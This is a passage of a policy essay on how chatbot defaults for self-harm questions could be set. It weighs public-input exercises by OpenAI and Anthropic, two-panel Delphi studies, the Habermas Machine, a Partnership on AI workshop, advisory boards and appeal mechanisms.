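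Supporters of the principle can reply that giving people a say doesn't require giving them an equal say. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose dividing power in proportion to people's stakes, which would give the woman more influence than a stranger. But this requires measuring the stakes, and people already disagree about how much a parent has at stake in another adult's conversation. The principle is more useful for noticing who has been left out than for calculating how much power each person should have.

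A second claim rests on knowledge. Sandra Harding and other standpoint theorists argue that people subject to an institution can see things about it that those in charge miss, though they usually have to work this out by reflecting on their experience with others. It is hard to decide who speaks for a divided group. *Lived Experience Participation in Suicide Prevention Activities in Australia, a Scoping Review* (Purdon, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) examined 42 studies and found no consistent definition of lived experience. Australia's main suicide prevention body includes anyone "touched by suicide in any way", while another organization lists having suicidal thoughts, surviving an attempt, supporting someone through a crisis and being bereaved.

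Both definitions include people on opposite sides of this dispute. A panel that mixed bereaved parents with survivors of suicide attempts could report that "people with lived experience" were evenly split over frank answers, when nearly all the parents were on one side and nearly all the survivors on the other. The woman in the example might not qualify for the panel, because her self-injury is non-suicidal.

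A defender of the standpoint argument can accept this and ask for separate panels. Disagreement within each panel would then be useful information rather than a problem for the argument. However, this reply makes people's experience a stronger reason to listen to them than to let them decide alone.

Elected governments make a third claim, that everyone they govern had an equal vote and can vote them out. The usual worry is that majorities mistreat minorities they dislike or don't understand. American courts have given extra protection to "discrete and insular minorities" for this reason. In *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argued that anonymous and scattered minorities can be even worse off, because they have trouble finding one another and organizing. People who hide self-injury from their families fit his description closely, and they would have to reveal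 that they self-injure to campaign for a frank default.

Defenders of democratic decision-making can answer that majorities often limit their own power by establishing rights, and that nobody elected the advocates, psychiatrists or product managers who would decide instead. A legislature also has to change its position in public.

The company can argue that it should decide because it built the chatbot, can change it quickly and has to answer for the results. Users who dislike its choices can go elsewhere, but that option doesn't help a bereaved parent who never had an account. Companies don't usually claim a right to settle moral questions. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) begins by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. OpenAI also says it trains models to follow instructions partly because it would otherwise be judging morality "at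 a very broad level". But it still makes some of those judgments when it decides which rules users can change.

Outside oversight can answer part of this objection. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they allowed OpenAI to restructure. The group considers the most important concession to be a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. This requirement limits the influence of profit on those decisions, but it doesn't determine which default to choose, since the woman and the parent are both part of humanity.

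### Asking the public

Companies have experimented with sharing some of this authority. In 2023 OpenAI announced grants for designing and testing democratic ways to set rules for AI. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to *Collective Alignment*, an OpenAI event announcement.

Anthropic has trained a model on principles drawn from public input. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organizers kept statements that had support in both. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, with more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model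 trained on them showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list and performed about equally well.

The list excluded statements that divided the two groups, including one that would have put individual liberty above collective welfare and another that would have done the reverse. The woman's case depends partly on which of the two takes priority, so the exercise left out the kind of principle that would have helped with it.

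The public's list remained an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from it, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. A general sample can therefore help a minority when most people sympathize with the minority's request. A group asking for frank answers about self-injury would find that sympathy much harder to win.

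OpenAI's 2025 exercise came closer to setting defaults. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that the company had selected. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI concluded that the public largely agreed with its rules. But some of that agreement could come from the ranking model's training and not from the rules, because the model had also learned from human preferences.

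OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

One disagreement concerned suicide. A researcher inferred from people's explanations that they wanted the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that an automated analysis of the same data had missed. Two months later, the Model Spec's rule on self-harm covered indirect signs of risk. The exercise may have contributed to that change, but by then OpenAI had other reasons to make it, including the Raines' lawsuit.

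*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a public follow-up dataset from some of the same researchers, pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the replies. Outsiders can see why a crowd preferred one reply, which makes the result easier to challenge. The dataset still measures preferences, and the people who supplied them get no power over the rules.

### Can a general sample decide for a small group?

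We learn little from these exercises about how to answer the woman, partly because so few participants would have relevant experience. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 people, 50 have self-injured and five have lost a child to suicide. If each participant reviews 12 of 500 prompts, 24 people see each prompt. On average, about one of them has self-injured, and only about one prompt in eight has a bereaved parent among its reviewers.

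Adding participants would not give either group more influence. If all 50 people who had self-injured voted for frankness, they would change the outcome only if between about 47% and 50% of the other 950 did too.

Still, the other 950 have some claim to be heard. Some will later have a child who self-injures, or will do so themselves, and for now they have the detachment courts look for in jurors. A general sample seems well suited to broad questions, such as whether adults are entitled to information that could harm only themselves, but less suited to judging whether a particular reply about a wound would feel like a reproach. An organizer could recruit extra people from the affected groups, let the other participants hear from them before voting, and report each group's results separately.

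People can change their views after hearing from others, and a survey of first reactions cannot show this. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is meant to produce such changes without a meeting. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and selected the one with the best support. Members criticized it, and the system wrote a revision that gave weight to minority objections as well as to the majority's view. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward.

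The groups discussed political questions, and no government had promised to act on what they wrote. An advantage of this method for a dispute over self-harm is that members never meet, so someone could describe injuring herself without having to say it to a room of strangers. But the parent would also never hear it from her directly, and hearing it that way might have changed the parent's mind.

A statement that everyone endorses may also settle very little. People who self-injure and bereaved parents could agree that a chatbot should "respond warmly and make help easy to find", and a company could satisfy that statement with either default. So organizers would have to ask about specific replies. They would also need someone independent to run the system if its developer had a stake in the result.

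### Requiring two panels to agree

Suicide researchers have used a procedure that stops one group from outvoting another. In a Delphi study, panels of experts rate a list of statements over several rounds of questionnaires. *Active involvement of people with lived experience of suicide in suicide research* (Krysinska, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) used two panels to write guidelines for involving people with lived experience in research. One panel had 44 people with lived experience of suicide, and the other had 29 suicide researchers, 14 of whom said they also had such experience.

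A statement entered the guidelines only if at least 80% of each panel rated it "important" or "essential". If only one panel reached 80%, or both were between 70% and 80%, the panels rated it once more, and the researchers dropped it if it fell short again. They dropped statements with less support without a second rating. Of 126 statements, 96 passed.

A minority of either panel could therefore veto a statement. Six of the 29 researchers could block one that all 44 people on the other panel wanted, even by answering "don't know/depends". Krysinska and colleagues kept the panels separate because pooling their ratings would have hidden the differences between them.

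Fifteen statements failed because the panels consistently disagreed. The lived-experience panel wanted 14 of them, and the researchers wanted the other one. The table shows second-round support for four of the 15.

| Statement | Lived-experience panel (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics should consult lived-experience groups about research priorities | 97.0 | 79.3 |
| Academics should treat a lived-experience researcher's voice as equal to others | 87.9 | 75.9 |
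| A project should involve more than one lived-experience researcher | 90.9 | 31.0 |
| Lived-experience researchers should be ready or in recovery | 78.8 | 86.2 |

Seven of the 14 statements that the lived-experience panel wanted failed by one researcher's rating. Each scored 79.3%, which means that 23 of the 29 researchers approved it, and 24 would have been enough. All seven would have passed if Krysinska and colleagues had pooled the panels' ratings.

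Both panels endorsed the counterpart to the second statement in the table, which was that lived-experience researchers should treat an academic's voice as equal to others. The guidelines therefore include equal treatment in one direction only, although they also include advice for academics to value what people with lived experience know. This imbalance came from applying the same threshold to each statement separately, and nobody intended it.

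*‘Wisdom Is Knowledge Plus Experience’*, a related interview study with 19 people with lived experience and 17 researchers, found that participants still experienced power imbalances when the two groups worked together. Formally fair rules may not remove these imbalances. Purdon and colleagues gave their own advisory committee members equal decision-making power, but report that in practice the members made suggestions and the lead author had the final say.

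A similar study addressed the woman's question more directly. For *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) asked 74 young people and 29 professionals what advice to give young people about discussing self-harm and suicide on social media. Most of the young people had experience of self-harm or suicide, and about a fifth had been bereaved by suicide. In the first round, the young people strongly supported posting first-aid advice for self-harm injuries, but the professionals did not. The participants never reached consensus on advice about self-harming without serious injury.

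The question was whether young people should post wound-care advice publicly, so the professionals' reluctance does not show that they would oppose such advice from a chatbot. Robinson and colleagues attribute the result to professionals not wanting young people to take such an active role in supporting others. The young people may also have had less influence in the second round, which only 43 of the 74 completed, compared with 24 of the 29 professionals.

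Both panels also rejected a recommendation to ask someone directly whether they are suicidal, despite evidence that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. Robinson and colleagues included an explanation of that evidence in the guidelines anyway and made clear that the panels had not endorsed it. This was a sensible way to keep readers from mistaking a vote on advice for a finding of fact.

The method has a bigger problem when it is used to set a chatbot's default behavior. A guideline's editors can leave out a subject the panels cannot agree on and let readers use their own judgment, but a chatbot has to respond somehow. As with disagreements among clinicians, no fallback is neutral. If the chatbot withholds the answer whenever the panels split, one panel can block a frank answer, but it takes both to stop the chatbot from withholding it. Whoever chooses the fallback therefore decides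 many of the questions the panels disagree on.

### A workshop and an advisory board

The most direct attempt to bring the different sides together over chatbots and self-harm took place on March 5 and 6, 2026. Saltz and Leibowicz report that Partnership on AI gathered more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices, including staff from AI companies, leaders of mental health organizations, researchers and people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to a person or organization without consent.

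*How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026) argued for such a meeting because companies were solving the same problems separately and consulting the same small pool of clinicians and affected users. By working together, companies would learn from one another's mistakes and take up less of the clinicians' and users' time.

The rule against attribution probably helped company employees speak openly, because they have legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet. But it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a participant with lived experience objected to something and was ignored. A family suing OpenAI may find the meeting's conclusions harder to trust because it was held at the company's offices, though the location does not show that OpenAI influenced them.

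The organizers wanted to identify best practices that people already agreed on, such as providing crisis resources. They did not initially focus on enforcement or liability. This was a reasonable way to get quick results, but it left the hardest disagreements for later.

After the workshop, Partnership on AI promised a continuing advisory group, an account of where company practices agree and differ, and three to five best practices with detailed guidance. It has since published the primer that participants read beforehand and an analysis of companies' current practices. The analysis sorts responses to users in crisis into six types and compares companies' policies, which largely fulfills the second promise. Partnership on AI says the analysis draws on its own research and on what AI companies' representatives said at the workshop.

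The analysis is dated June 11, 2026, on Partnership on AI's mental health page and was the only item listed there in late August. Neither the best practices nor a list of the advisory group's members seems to have appeared. According to the analysis, the infrastructure for coordinated action "does not yet exist". So far the workshop has produced a better description of the defaults but no visible change to them.

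An advisory board of people with lived experience can be more specific about what it wants. One such board, which advises a suicide prevention center at UMass Chan Medical School, helped write the school's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026), a tip sheet for researchers who are developing AI tools or seeking funding for them. The tip sheet recommends that developers involve people with a range of experience, from acute to long-term suicidal despair, in designing the tools.

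The tip sheet opposes sending police or an ambulance because an AI considers someone at risk, on the grounds that AI cannot accurately assess acute suicide risk. It also recommends that tools:

- offer support and resources to anyone who asks about suicide methods or shares suicidal thoughts, and avoid reinforcing those thoughts
- consider showing mental health resources in a banner or link, so that users don't have to ask for them
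- build in breaks, and avoid daily reminders that encourage people to rely on the tool

These requests do not all favor one side of the dispute. People who fear active rescue would welcome the first demand, while many bereaved parents would welcome the list. The tip sheet also includes a question about how to block a tool from "providing support for suicidal or self-harm behavior". Like OpenAI's rule against enabling self-harm, that phrase leaves it unclear whether wound-care advice is allowed. A company would misunderstand this board if it assumed that people with lived experience always want frankness.

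The board's influence is limited because the tip sheet is written for researchers and no AI company has to respond to it. A company could give such a board more power by agreeing to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejects.

### Dividing up the woman's question

The woman's message raises several questions that call for different procedures. Clinicians should decide from the medical evidence which signs of infection need treatment tonight. People who have been in her position should judge how a reply would come across to someone exhausted and ashamed. An advisory board could read drafts and identify phrases that sound accusatory.

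Separate panels would be better suited to deciding whether the chatbot should give the advice at all. The company could recruit a panel of people who self-injure and a panel of relatives bereaved by suicide, and require both to approve each part of the answer. Both might accept telling the user when a wound needs urgent care, since even a parent who wants caution would probably want her to know that. They might also agree on instructions for keeping the wound clean, although the first-round split in the #chatsafe study suggests that some people would object. They would probably disagree about advice on safer self-injury.

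The company would then need its fallback rule, which a larger public sample could choose before anyone knew which questions would split the panels. For example, the rule could let adults get information that could harm only themselves unless clinicians rate the risk of death above a certain level, or it could require caution in every split. People might accept such a rule more readily if they did not yet know which side it would favor. The sample would be deciding how to balance an adult's freedom against protecting life, which concerns everyone. A legislature could still overrule the sample's choice.

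A tool like the Habermas Machine might help with wording once people agree on the substance. It could, for instance, help the panels draft a short warning that a crisis line may send help without consent. It would be less useful for deciding whether to offer advice on safer self-injury, because there may be no wording that both groups accept.

The company would still be responsible for turning the decision into training and filters, checking whether the chatbot follows it, and correcting the chatbot if it doesn't.

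### Appeal and review

Suppose the chatbot refuses to discuss the woman's wound, and she thinks the refusal was wrong. She first needs to know whether it followed a rule or made a mistake. OpenAI says it publishes its rules partly so that people can tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature". A mistake needs correcting, but an objection to the rule itself should go to someone who didn't write the rule.

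Social media offers a partial model. Since 2020, users have been able to appeal some of Meta's decisions about posts to its Oversight Board. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations. Restoring a post weeks later can still do some good, but reversing a chatbot's refusal weeks later would not help the woman look after her wound. An appeal about a chatbot would be useful mainly for changing the answers that later users get, so the power to change policy matters more than the power to reverse individual decisions.

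An appeal would also have to protect her privacy. If she had to give her name and submit the conversation, she would be disclosing her self-injury to strangers, when she had used the chatbot to avoid telling anyone. She should be able to submit an excerpt anonymously, or ask an advocacy group to bring a complaint on behalf of many users. The reviewers could then publish their reasons without identifying her. OpenAI compares its rules to a constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases to show how it applies. Published decisions could show how OpenAI's rules apply to self-harm.

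The rule would need regular review even if nobody appealed. New evidence might change the case for wound-care advice, and a new model might follow the same rule differently. The company could set a review date and say in advance what findings would change the rule. To review the rule fairly, the company would have to look for harm from refusals as well as from frank answers. The panels should also publish the questions on which they split, as Krysinska and colleagues did, so that later reviewers know which decisions rested on agreement and which on the fallback. Replacing some panel members at each review would keep the first group's views from becoming permanent.

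Parents should be able to appeal too, since a default can affect them even if they never use the chatbot. A parent whose adult daughter has died may believe that a frank answer contributed to her death, but the evidence is in a conversation that the daughter may have wanted to keep from her family. An independent reviewer could read the conversation in confidence and tell the parent whether the chatbot followed its rules and whether the rules should change, without revealing everything the daughter wrote. Some parents would find it unbearable not to know the rest, and some people who self-injure would object to anyone reading their conversations after they died. When users write their instructions for a crisis, the company could ask who may read their conversations if they die.
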